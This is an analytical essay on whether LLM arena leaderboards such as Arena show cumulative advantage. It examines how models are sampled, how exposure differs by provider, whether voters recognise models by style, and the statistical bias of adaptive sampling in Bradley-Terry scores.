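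Visible counts made success less predictable for all 13 models. The models that don't reason before answering were on average more than twice as unpredictable as MusicLab's human visitors, while three of the five reasoning models were slightly more predictable than the humans when the list was sorted. The human rankings moved closer to quality over time, but with the sorted list the models' rankings on average hardly did.

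Hashemi and colleagues warn that the tasks differed too much for a controlled comparison with humans, who heard the songs and could try as many as they liked. For arenas, the experiment is mainly a warning about replacing human voters with language models and letting them see the current ranking. It doesn't show that people voting blind would behave this way.

Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, tested whether the "rich get richer" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They ranked models by downloads, so their chart is closer to MusicLab than Arena's ranking is. They expected that if popularity led to more popularity, the 1,000 most popular models would stay much the same. About half the list changed between one snapshot and the next. Over four snapshots, 2,535 different models appeared in the top 1,000, compared with 1,127 packages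 in the top 1,000 of NPM, a registry of JavaScript code. This is decent evidence against a permanent lock-in but weaker evidence against cumulative advantage, since a model can benefit from its popularity for months and still lose its place when a much better one comes out.

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) compares the concentration of influence among benchmarks with cumulative advantage in other fields of knowledge. That might help explain why so many developers care about Arena, but it doesn't explain which model ranks first there.

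### How exposure could still raise a score

The example of the two equally good models assumed that voters judge only the answers, that every opponent is equally strong, and that nobody acts on the results except to show a model more often. Real arenas may break these assumptions in at least five ways:

- Swayed voters: users may recognise a well-known model by its style and prefer its answer because of its reputation.
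- Statistical bias: if a site shows a model less after an unlucky start, its score may stay too low for lack of new votes, while extra battles soon correct a lucky score.
- Unequal opponents: when votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, different rules for pairing models can produce different scores and rankings even with unlimited votes, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).
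- Selection among variants: a developer that tests many private variants and publishes the highest scorer may be picking the luckiest one as well as the best.
- Training on arena data: a developer whose models appear in more battles can collect more prompts and votes, and use them to train a model that wins more often.

Arena's policy states that scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities, because it reweights the votes. In the version that LMSYS described, a vote's weight is inversely proportional to the chance of drawing that pair of models, so each vote on a pair drawn a tenth as often counts ten times as much. Reweighting addresses uneven matching, but it can't stop voters from recognising a model or developers from using what they learn in the arena.

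Selection and training can also raise a company's best score even if no single model gains from its own extra battles, because the company can use one model's battles to choose or build another. An experiment that gave two copies of the same model different amounts of exposure would miss both effects.

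## Exposure: which models are shown, and how often

Premise 1 is that Arena gives more battles to models that win early. Over the years the site has described two ways of choosing which models to show, and the premise would be false under one and at least partly true under the other.

### Drawing the least certain pair

Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS described a rule in 2024 for spending votes where they would be most informative. If a pair of models $a$ has had $n_a$ votes so far, its chance of being the next battle is

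$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}}$$

Here $\hat\Sigma_a$ is the estimated variance of the votes on that pair. The first square root is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is what it would be after one more vote. The rule therefore favours the pairs whose uncertainty another vote would reduce most. This is a form of adaptive sampling, or choosing the next battle based on earlier results.

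If two pairs of models split their votes in the same proportion, but one pair has 100 votes and the other has 400, the pair with 100 is about eight times as likely to come up next. With equal numbers of votes, a pair that splits its votes evenly is about 2.3 times as likely to come up as a pair in which one model wins 95% of the time, because the lopsided pair's result is easier to predict.

This rule does not favor the winning model, because a pair with a 70–30 record has the same variance whichever model is ahead. Each battle between two models also makes their next one less likely, unlike in the Pólya urn, where success makes further success more likely. New models do get many battles at first, because a pair with 10 votes is more than 900 times as likely to be chosen as a pair with the same variance and 1,000 votes.

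LMSYS tested the rule on simulated votes, using strengths fitted to 213,576 real votes. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a set precision took 6,800 votes with random sampling and 4,400 with the rule. Estimating the scores themselves took 17,200 votes with random sampling and 16,400 with the rule, a much smaller reduction. So a site that publishes only scores loses little precision by sampling pairs at random.

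It isn't clear whether the live site ever used the rule, or for how long. LMSYS wrote that it concentrated votes on models of similar strength, but Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the rule was in use in 2025 and urged the site to adopt it.

### What the site has said about sampling

The LMSYS policy (2024), last updated in May of that year, set no sampling rates. The organisers added models they thought users wanted to see, and kept each listed model on the site for at least two weeks.

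In November 2024, researchers at Cohere asked the organisers why Aya Expanse, one of the company's open models, seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones. Singh and colleagues report that the organisers published a new policy that December, committing to a consistent sampling rate across models. They also cite the policy as their source for saying that new models were given extra weight, so "consistent" can't have meant that every model was sampled equally often.

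By spring 2025 the site was open about favouring some models. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) explained that the site "upsampled" the best models and the newest ones, showing them more often. Users wanted frequent access to the best models, and extra battles helped the scores of new models settle sooner.

Showing new models more often serves the same purpose as the uncertainty rule. Showing the best models more often conflicts with that rule, which would show them less because they tend to have plenty of votes already. Only the preference for the best models makes exposure depend on past wins.

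The policy's wording has since become vaguer. Arena's April 2026 version still named new and leading models as examples of those it showed more often. The latest version, online in late October 2026, drops the examples and allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience." User experience was the original reason for showing the best models more often, so the new wording permits the practice, but outsiders can't tell from it whether Arena still does this. Neither version gives the size of any adjustment.

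Both versions also contain a promise that every battle will include at least one public model and that at least 20% will be between public models only. Unreleased models could still appear in up to 80% of battles and fill up to 40% of the places across all battles.

A preference for leading models could let in more or less luck, depending on how Arena defines "leading". In 2025, according to Singh and colleagues, the top ten models got extra weight. On 22 November 2026, Arena's tenth text model had 1,501 points and its eleventh had 1,498, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the same rule still applies, only the tenth model gets the extra weight.

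Luck matters even more when there are few votes. In December 2025, a Baidu model led Arena's French-language leaderboard with a score of 1503 ± 47 from only 179 votes, while the third-placed model had 1,111. The Baidu model's rank spread ran from 1 to 38.

### Sampling rates in early 2025

The audit by Singh and colleagues is the best outside evidence of what the site did. They combined records of about 2 million battles with old copies of the leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 providers. These sources left out private models and had little data on recent sampling, so the team also wrote a program that collected 5,864 battles by visiting the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025. The program asked the models who they were, which made the site discard the votes, and voted for a tie as a further precaution.

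For each provider, the team reported the highest share of a day's battles in which any one of its models appeared. They counted only days with at least 100 battles in the sample. These are some of the peaks:

| Provider | Model | Status | Battles that day | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma | Private | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | Public for one day | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
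| xAI | anonymous-test | Private | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia | Private | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Reka | margherita-plain | Private | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

If the site had drawn uniformly from 50 models, each would have appeared in 4% of battles. Fifty is a rough guess at the number available, but Reka's rate is close to 4% and the two highest rates are far above it.

However, the peaks exaggerate the differences between providers. A provider with many models, observed over many days, has more chances of an unusually high figure, and the team saw 25 Google models but only one from Reka. The daily samples are also small, so the margin of error on GPT-4.5's rate is about nine percentage points either way.

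Singh and colleagues concluded that the site favoured proprietary models. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not dispute the sampling rates, but said that the site showed the best models more often "regardless of provider" and that the biggest labs often had several of those models.

Novelty explains the highest peaks better than past success does. Of the four models at the top of the table, three were unreleased and the fourth had come out the day before, so none had a long record of wins. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o of 20 November 2024 did have such a record, as it had reached first place on the day it came out, but its highest rate in the sample was only 7.3%, on 2 February 2025. Two days earlier, Google's unreleased enigma had reached 34.2%.

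But Reka's model was new too, so novelty can't be the whole explanation. On 9 March it appeared in 5 of 151 battles, while xAI's Grok 3, which had reached first place five days earlier, appeared in 16. That difference is probably too large to be chance. It could reflect a policy of showing leading models more often, favouritism towards a larger company, or a limit on how many requests Reka's servers could handle. The scraped battles aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

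### More models, more battles

A company can increase its exposure by entering more models, even if no single model gets special treatment. On 31 January 2025, two private Google models, enigma and goblin, filled 88 of the 304 places in the 152 battles that Singh and colleagues recorded. On 12 March, three private Meta models filled 59 of 304. When Cohere entered three private variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

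Visitors cast a limited number of votes each day, so these entries leave fewer battles for other models. LMArena replied that larger labs submit more models because they develop more, and that any provider could submit as many as the site had room for. That may be a fair rule for access, but it still gives more exposure to companies that can afford to build many versions.

Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the site's data by counting the battles its models fought. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs.

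Proprietary models had 61.4% of the data. Open-weight models, which anyone can download but often under restrictions, had 29.7%, and fully open-source models had 8.9%. Part of this gap exists because there were more proprietary models. The team counted 83 open-weight and 41 open-source models among the 243, which leaves about 119 proprietary ones. If every model had received equal exposure, proprietary models would have had about 49% of the data. The average proprietary model had about 1.4 times the exposure of the average open-weight model and 2.4 times that of the average open-source model.

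LMArena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, and that the 8.8% figure for "open source" left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena is right about the label, since many readers would count those models as open. But the objection doesn't overturn the audit's estimate, because the two open categories together come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's own figure.

LMArena's figure of "nearly 41%", if it measures what the spring 2025 post describes, probably means less exposure for open models than the 38.6% in Singh and colleagues' audit. The post describes the share of battles involving an open model, while the audit counts the share of places, two per battle. Open models filled about 20% of all places if only one model in each of those battles was open, and about 41% if both were. The two figures may also cover different periods.

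### Retirement

The largest change in exposure comes when the site stops showing a model. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although the site's public code listed only 47 as retired. They called the 205 "silently deprecated" because the site had cut their sampling to almost nothing without telling the developers.

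Counting both official and silent retirements, the site had retired 89% of open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 80% of proprietary ones. These differences are modest, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the models' ages or scores. The paper also reports that 64% of the silently retired models were open, but this seems inconsistent with its own counts, since 64% would be 131 models and the paper counts 124.

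In its response, LMArena did not contest the number of retirements and promised to mark retired models clearly. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* then provided for a public list to record them from 15 June 2025, and the current policy keeps that list.

Arena retires some models for reasons unrelated to their results, such as when a developer shuts down the service that runs a model or releases a newer version. It also reserves the right to retire a model when several providers offer cheaper ones with strictly better Arena scores. This rule, which removes weak models rather than promoting strong ones, is the clearest link in the written policy between a model's results and its later exposure.

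The earlier policy, as quoted by Singh and colleagues, allowed a model to be retired only after 3,000 votes. If the site followed that rule, early luck would seldom be the reason a low-scoring model was retired. After 3,000 votes the margin of error is about ±12 points, which is wide enough to reorder close rivals, but a model well below the leaders is unlikely to be there by bad luck alone. Retiring a model also changes the opponents that the remaining models face, which can affect their scores.

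### Votes on the current leaderboard

A model's vote count is a running total, so it depends on both how long the model has been on the site and how often the site shows it. Arena's changelog makes it possible to separate the two, because it records when models were added to the text leaderboard. The table below lists those dates for five leading models, alongside the November 2026 votes and scores given earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) appears to be the version that Arena first listed as "thinking".

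| Model | Added in 2026 | Score | Votes | Votes per week since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 30 September | 1520 | 27,193 | about 3,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 25 September | 1506 | 18,286 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 2 September | 1503 | 22,408 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 10 June | 1504 | 45,315 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 9 February | 1503 | 84,188 | about 2,100 |

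The four Claude models have very different vote totals but similar weekly averages. Opus 4.6 has more than four times as many votes as Opus 5.5 mainly because it has been on the leaderboard about five times as long. Gemini 4 Argon has the highest score of the five and by far the highest weekly average, as expected from premise 1, but it is also the newest. Recent models' averages are also somewhat too high because their totals include votes cast before they joined the leaderboard.

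Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, made by the same company, give a cleaner comparison because both were well established by September. Early that month, Opus 4.6 had a score of 1505 from 72,099 votes, and Fable 5 had an almost identical score of 1507 from 27,189 votes. Over about the next eleven weeks, Opus 4.6 gained 12,089 votes, while Fable 5, the newer model, gained 18,126, or 50% more.

Opus 4.6 averaged about 2,400 votes a week before September and about 1,100 afterwards, although its score fell by only two points. Fable 5's average fell less, from about 2,200 to 1,600. Changes in the site's traffic and new competitors could explain some of the decline, but not the difference between the two models.

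Opus 4.6 also shows how little a score can change as votes accumulate. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a third-party copy of the leaderboard from spring 2026, gave the model's thinking version a score of 1502 ± 6 from about 12,000 votes. By November, that version had seven times as many votes, and its score had risen by one point. One model isn't enough to determine whether exposure raises scores, especially because other models' results can shift the whole scale.

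These counts support only a weak version of premise 1. A poor score can get a model retired, and a high score has sometimes brought extra battles, but much of the extra exposure goes to new models and fades as they age. A model's weekly number of battles can fall by more than half even while it stays near the top of the ranking.

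## Social influence: whether popularity can sway voters who see no names

Unlike MusicLab's visitors, Arena voters comparing two unnamed answers can't see which one is the popular choice. Reputation can influence a vote only if the voter guesses which model wrote an answer and that guess changes the voter's choice.

Arena also draws new models for each battle, even if the user stays in the same chat, so a user who has just learned that Claude wrote the answer on the left can make little use of that knowledge in the next battle.

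### When a name slips out

Models sometimes name themselves. In 2024, LMSYS dealt with this by searching conversations for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "OpenAI" and "Anthropic", and discarding any that contained them. This also removes harmless conversations, such as a question about OpenAI's history, but losing some valid votes is safer here than keeping votes from people who may have seen a model's name.

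In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently across all votes, including the filter for revealed identities. The rankings barely changed, so leaked names had probably not been distorting them much. But Arena fixed several other problems in the same update, so the effect of this filter alone isn't clear.

Arena used to collect votes for its video rankings on Discord, where community members could see one another's prompts and the resulting videos, and could vote on videos they hadn't requested. A shared channel gives people a chance to read others' reactions before voting. Since moving to its current website, Arena has accepted video votes only from the person who wrote the prompt.

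None of these measures can catch a user who recognises a model's style and says nothing about it.

### Recognising a model by its style

Software can accurately identify which chatbot wrote an answer. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots. When they gave it new answers, it picked the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

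Length and formatting don't explain this result. In a test with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell only to 93.0% when the researchers asked the models for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Shuffling the words of each answer also made little difference, so the signal lies largely in which words a model uses. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

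How easily a model can be identified from its text also depends on the task. *Beyond Via* (2026) tested classifiers on academic abstracts that language models had polished. Polishing leaves a model less room for its own style. Accuracy was 80% to 90% when the classifiers chose between two models and about 60% when they chose among four.

These classifiers learned from labelled examples. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, instead showed leading language models a single text and asked which model had written it, without giving them examples or a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but only 35.1% of those from the other eight. It identified the exact model for only one of the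 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

So style reveals a model's company much more readily than its version. A voter who could recognise style equally well could favour Claude models in general, but would struggle to favour the highest-ranked Claude over the one before it. Any benefit from reputation would then go to all of a company's models.

A company's reputation might also benefit a competitor's models. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Voters who made the same mistake would be judging those models by Claude's reputation.

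No one seems to have tested how often Arena's voters recognise a model. They get practice, because the site reveals the names after each vote, and some of the cues Desai and colleagues report are easy to see. Claude puts spaces around its dashes, GPT models use curly quotation marks, and Gemini piles up adjectives. But people may be far worse at this than software. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts judged whether the therapist in a transcript was a human or an AI. They were right 56% of the time. Two-thirds of the transcripts came from AI, so answering "AI" every time would have been right 67% of the time. This is only weak evidence that voters can't recognise models, because telling Claude from Gemini is a different task and regular Arena users may have had more practice at it than the experts had at theirs.

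Organised groups could also exploit recognisable styles to promote a favourite model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes work with Arena's developers on defences against this.

### Whether a known name changes the vote

Nobody appears to have measured how much a model's reputation shifts votes in an arena. The obvious experiment is to show the names in a random share of battles and compare those votes with the blind ones. Arena keeps the votes from its named comparisons for research, but users pick the models in those comparisons and may ask different questions. A gap between the named and blind votes therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of the names.

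*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a leaderboard reputation. Participants chose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and one with three, in a display inspired by Arena's leaderboard. Both models were GPT-4o mini. In the group that also saw an energy label, the 68 people who picked the three-star model rated its quality lower and reported less satisfaction than the 105 who picked the five-star one, with a median satisfaction of 5.33 compared with 6.00.

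Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, which is plausible. But the participants chose their own model, and people who give up performance to save energy may be harder to please with a chatbot. Assigning the stars at random would have told these explanations apart.

Other experiments did control the labels, but the labels attributed each text to a human or an AI. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) is the closest to a battle, since participants chose between a human's passage and an AI's. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, presenting the AI passage as human-written, the figure rose to 61.5%.

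In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated advice more highly when it was labelled as human-written. The label's effect was 0.26 standard deviations, about half the effect of who had actually written the text. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that a non-AI label raised the ratings of AI advice by 0.42 standard deviations compared with no label, but relabelling expert advice made comparatively little difference.

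A label can also change what people think of a model without changing how they respond to it. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate GPT-4o, introduced as either an American or a Chinese chatbot. Participants initially trusted the "Chinese" model's intentions less, but it changed their minds just as much. The experiment didn't measure preference or test the effect of leaderboard position, but it is a good reason not to assume that every difference in reputation affects votes.

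Researchers have tested actual model names mainly on AI judges, so their results, which are mixed, provide little evidence about people. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), swapping the names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on blog posts moved the judges' preference votes by up to 50 percentage points, but the posts covered only ten titles. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. Each of its eight AI judges ranked eight answers to 200 medical questions, and revealing who wrote the answers changed the judges' bias towards their own answers by less than a tenth of a rank.

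### Battles that start in a direct chat

A more concrete leak comes from the battles that Arena has, since March 2026, been starting partway through direct chats, where a user talks to one model. After voting, the user returns to the direct chat, according to a help page from Arena (2026). The two competing models are anonymous, but the user knows which model wrote the earlier replies because they chose it by name.

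When Arena began counting these votes on 12 May, it said it would gradually add those from the previous two months. The new votes noticeably increased the daily total and shifted the mix of prompts toward long questions, hard questions and coding. Arena drops the battles that users skip, so every remaining battle has a winner.

Arena found that models have an advantage in battles that continue from earlier replies by the same company's models, so popularity can affect votes. If many users choose to chat with Claude, many of these battles start from Claude's replies, which gives other Claude models an advantage. A high rank could then lead more users to choose Claude for direct chats. That last step is a guess, but Arena could test it by checking whether direct chats with a model increase when it reaches first place.

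The advantage could have several causes. A reply from a related model may fit better with the conversation so far. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, compared the wording of answers in public Arena data and found that models from the same company write more alike than unrelated models do, even across generations. Another possible cause is taste, since people who choose Claude probably like how Claude models write. Related models might also be better at continuing one another's work, for example in a long piece of code.

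Arena corrects for this advantage in its text, vision, search and document rankings. It has named the variables it added but not published the full equation. A natural version is

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \xi_A - \xi_B + \beta d + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the battle began in a direct chat and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the advantage model A gets from being on the left in battles that did. The variable $s_A$ is 1 if A comes from the same company as the earlier replies and 0 otherwise, and $s_B$ is defined the same way for B. If both models or neither come from that company, the last term is zero. Otherwise $\gamma$ counts as an effect of the conversation, not of the model's strength.

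Arena hasn't published the size of $\gamma$, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the advantage is worth 20 points, 30% of a model's votes come from direct chats, and its company's models wrote the earlier replies in 40% of those chats. The advantage then applies to 12% of the model's votes and, without a correction, would raise its score by roughly 2.4 points. A model whose company's models wrote the earlier replies in only 5% of direct chats would gain 0.3 points. The difference of about 2 points would come entirely from which models users chose to chat with.

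The correction removes this difference if the advantage is the same for every company, but a single $\gamma$ can only capture an average. If the advantage were 30 points for the popular company and the fitted value were 20, the remaining 10 points would still apply to 12% of the votes and add about 1.2 points to the score. The correction also assumes that the advantage depends on a shared company. If Kimi K3 writes like Claude, it might benefit from following Claude's replies, but the term would treat the two models as unrelated.

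Another assumption is that the advantage is a bias. When Arena introduced a similar adjustment for the style of answers, it explained that what counts as a distorting factor is partly a matter of interpretation. Removing the advantage makes sense for a general ranking if users' taste causes it, but if related models really do continue one another's work better, the correction removes something useful to anyone who switches between models from the same company.

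Arena could test the first assumption by fitting a separate $\gamma$ for each company and publishing the values with their margins of error. It could also compare scores from direct-chat battles with scores from ordinary ones on similar prompts. If the correction works, the companies that users choose most often for direct chats should score no better in direct-chat battles than in ordinary ones.

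Finding the cause of the advantage would take an experiment. With users' consent, Arena could start some direct chats with a randomly chosen, unnamed model. Users' tastes would then be unrelated to which model wrote the earlier replies, so any remaining advantage would have to come from the replies themselves. Having another model reword the replies wouldn't be enough, because Sun and colleagues could still identify the original model from reworded text more than 90% of the time.

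### How large the effect could be

The authorship experiment gives a rough scale for the effect of recognition. A rise from 55.3% to 61.5% is worth about 44 Arena points. The shift would be that large if every voter knew who wrote both answers and cared about it as much as those participants cared about human authorship. If voters recognised the models in only 10% of battles, the shift would be about 4 points. At 50% it would be about 22 points, nearly the gap between first and tenth place in late November 2026. Arena could easily measure how often voters recognise models by asking some of them to guess before it reveals the names.

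Even a high recognition rate might not change the order at the top much. The ten leading models in late November all came from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and the effects of reputation largely cancel out when both companies in a battle are well regarded. A lesser-known company competing against these three would be at a greater disadvantage.

Arena is also large enough to measure directly, and easily, how much visible names shift votes. It would need roughly 9,800 blind votes and as many with the names visible to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of two percentage points in the win rate, or about 14 Arena points. The best battles to use would be those between models from well-known and little-known companies, where reputation is most likely to affect votes.

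Popularity can also affect who votes. LMSYS reported surges in voting when it added models or updated the leaderboard, and in September 2025 Arena attributed a rise in image requests to a single Google model, nicknamed "nano-banana". Visitors who come to find a particular model have more reason than others to try to recognise it.

Recognition produces cumulative advantage only if a lucky lead creates enough reputation to sustain itself. A model that gets 20 points ahead by chance could keep that lead through reputation alone only if voters recognised it in about 45% of its battles and were as impressed by those 20 points as participants in the authorship experiment were by the word "human". That seems very unlikely, especially since style rarely reveals the exact model. A famous company could gain a few points through recognition, and perhaps another point or two through direct chats, which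 is enough to swap close neighbours in the ranking. But popularity in MusicLab worked mainly by influencing which songs people chose to try, and voters in an ordinary battle have no such choice.

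## Bias: whether more battles raise a score

If a site shows a model more often because it has been winning, the extra battles can bias the model's average, usually downward, even when every voter judges fairly.

### The smallest case

Suppose a model wins each battle with probability ½, and the site gives it a second battle only if it wins the first. If it loses the first, its recorded win rate stays at 0. If it wins the first, it finishes with either two wins out of two or one out of two, which average 0.75. Its expected recorded win rate is

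$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.375$$

which is below its true rate of 0.5.

Of 1,000 such models, about 500 would lose their only battle, 250 would win twice, and 250 would win once and lose once. Together they would win 750 of 1,500 battles, or half. But their win rates would average only 37.5%, because a model with one battle counts as much as a model with two.

The second battle lowers the winners' average from 100% to 75%. With eight extra battles instead of one, it would fall to 55.6%, and the average across all 1,000 models would fall to 27.8%. The extra battles correct the winners' lucky start, but the losers get no extra battles to correct their unlucky one, so they would still be at zero.

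### When the bias is negative and when it is positive

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version of this result. They studied what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit, where someone repeatedly picks one of several options, sees the result, and uses it to decide what to pick next. The proof needs two conditions:

- Exploit: if the rule would pick an option with a given average, it would also pick that option with a higher average, all else being equal.
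- Independence of irrelevant options: when the rule passes over an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks.

Under these conditions, after any fixed number of rounds, each option's expected average is at or below its true mean. The two are equal only if an option's own results have no effect on how often the rule picks it. With just two options, the first condition is enough.

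Nie and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with three options and 500 rounds. The averages for all three options came out too low. The best option's bias soon disappeared under a rule that gave little-tested options another chance. It persisted under a rule that always picked the option with the highest current average, because that rule sometimes stopped picking the best option after a bad start.

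Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the bias. If $\hat\mu$ is an option's recorded average and $N$ is the number of times the rule picked it, then

$$E[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{E[N]}$$

In the smallest case, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of battles is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125, as before. The bias is negative whenever the average and the number of battles are positively correlated.

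Nie and colleagues' theorem applies to an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. Stopping when the results look good biases the recorded win rate upwards instead. If a tester runs a model with a true win rate of ½ until its first win, the model's expected recorded win rate is about 0.69. Picking the option with the best record also biases the result upwards, so a developer can gain by testing several private variants and publishing the best. When sampling, stopping and picking all depend on the results, the overall bias can be upward or downward.

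Arena's policy rules out the most obvious form of favourable stopping for public models. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it can't pause or end the test, and it publishes the score when testing is complete. A developer can still withdraw an unreleased model early.

### From averages to Bradley-Terry scores

The theorem doesn't apply directly to arena scores because they aren't simple averages. Each vote affects two models, so if A's recorded win rate against B is too low, B's against A is too high by the same amount, and the bias can't be negative for both. A bias that lowered every score equally wouldn't change the ranking.

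The reasoning about lucky and unlucky starts does apply when a new model faces opponents with tens of thousands of votes each. Their estimated strengths barely change, so the new model's score rises and falls with its own win rate. If the site shows the model less after an unlucky start, its score stays too low for longer.

The best evidence on full Bradley-Terry fits comes from school marking, where examiners compare pairs of essays and software turns their choices into Bradley-Terry strengths. Some schemes choose pairs adaptively by matching essays that seem close in strength, because those comparisons are the most informative. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) shows that the same set of results gives the same estimates whether the pairs were chosen randomly or adaptively. Once the earlier results are known, the chance of choosing a pair doesn't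 depend on the unknown strengths, so it drops out of the calculation.

Adaptive pairing makes extreme sets of results more likely. When two strong items are compared, one has to win, and beating a strong rival makes it look even stronger. In Hamilton and Tawn's simulation of 100 items with 20 comparisons each, adaptive pairing produced estimates that were too high for strong items and too low for weak ones.

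They found the same stretching in real marks for 150 English essays. With adaptive pairing and about 14 comparisons per essay, the estimated strengths had a standard deviation of 4.60. With all the available data, about 31 comparisons per essay, it was 1.52. On Arena's scale, those would be about 800 and 264 points. A correction suited to adaptive pairing reduced the 4.60 to between 1.43 and 1.91, depending on its setting.

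The pattern probably differs from Nie and colleagues' result because the marking scheme responded to closeness, not success. The uncertainty rule that LMSYS described in 2024 should similarly stretch unweighted win rates. If a model truly beats a rival 70% of the time, a lucky run makes the pair look more lopsided, so the rule shows the pair less often. By Shin and colleagues' formula, the stronger model's recorded win rate is then slightly too high. With thousands of votes per model, the effect would be far smaller than in the essay data.

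No one seems to have proved which way adaptive sampling biases a Bradley-Terry score when the number of votes is limited. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that such a bias can arise and that an earlier study of the model's convergence assumed non-adaptive sampling. Hamilton and Tawn point out that the estimate has no explicit formula, which is one obstacle to a proof. According to Wang, Shah and Ravi's *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), the standard fit has some bias even without adaptive sampling.

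Arena's promise that reweighting keeps scores unbiased is stronger than the mathematics supports. LMSYS showed that its reweighted estimate of a pair's win rate is exactly unbiased, but the guarantee for Bradley-Terry scores holds only in large samples. Neither result covers a pair with no chance of being drawn, because that pair gets no new votes to reweight.

### What a minimum of 1,000 votes does

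Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes before listing limits how much harm an unlucky start can do. Suppose a site judges a new model after its first $n$ battles, all against equally strong opponents whose scores are already known. The model gets another $8n$ battles if its score is above its true strength and none if it is below. This rule is much harsher than anything Arena has described. The table shows the average remaining error in Arena points.

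| Battles before the site reacts | After an unlucky start | After a lucky start | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −27.7 | +3.1 | −12.3 |
| 1,000 | −8.8 | +1.0 | −3.9 |
| 3,000 | −5.1 | +0.6 | −2.2 |

The lucky models end up only slightly too high, while the unlucky ones stay well below their true strength. Showing winners more often therefore produces cumulative disadvantage more than cumulative advantage, because a model that does badly early gets fewer battles in which to recover. The extra battles don't raise a leader's score, but the leader may stay ahead of an equally good rival whose score stayed too low after early losses.

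Another 2,000 battles, a moderate number, would cut the average shortfall of the unlucky models in the middle row from 8.8 points to 2.9.

Luck matters only for models near the cut-off for extra battles. After 1,000 battles the standard error is about 11 points, so a model whose true strength is 50 points above the cut-off would almost never score below it. Nie and colleagues likewise expect the bias to be largest where a little luck changes how often the rule picks an option.

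The protection depends on when the site starts using results to set sampling rates. Arena's minimum applies to listing a model, and the policy doesn't rule out using earlier votes to set those rates. If Arena started after 100 votes, the top row of the table would apply.

Luck can affect rankings for single topics more than overall rankings. In October 2026, the plausible ranks of the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ran from 1 to 29, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. But Arena uses the overall score when it retires a model because cheaper ones are better, so bad luck in mathematics alone shouldn't make a model miss many battles.

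### Order effects in Elo

Arena's old Elo ratings depended on the order of the games even when that order had no effect on which games took place. The form of the update explains why. For a single game, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to A's rating is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial R_A}\Big[S_A \ln E_A + (1-S_A)\ln(1-E_A)\Big] = \frac{\ln 10}{400}\,(S_A - E_A)$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Elo's update, $K(S_A - E_A)$, is a step of size $K$ towards ratings that make the latest result more probable. Since the step size doesn't shrink as games accumulate, the ratings never settle.

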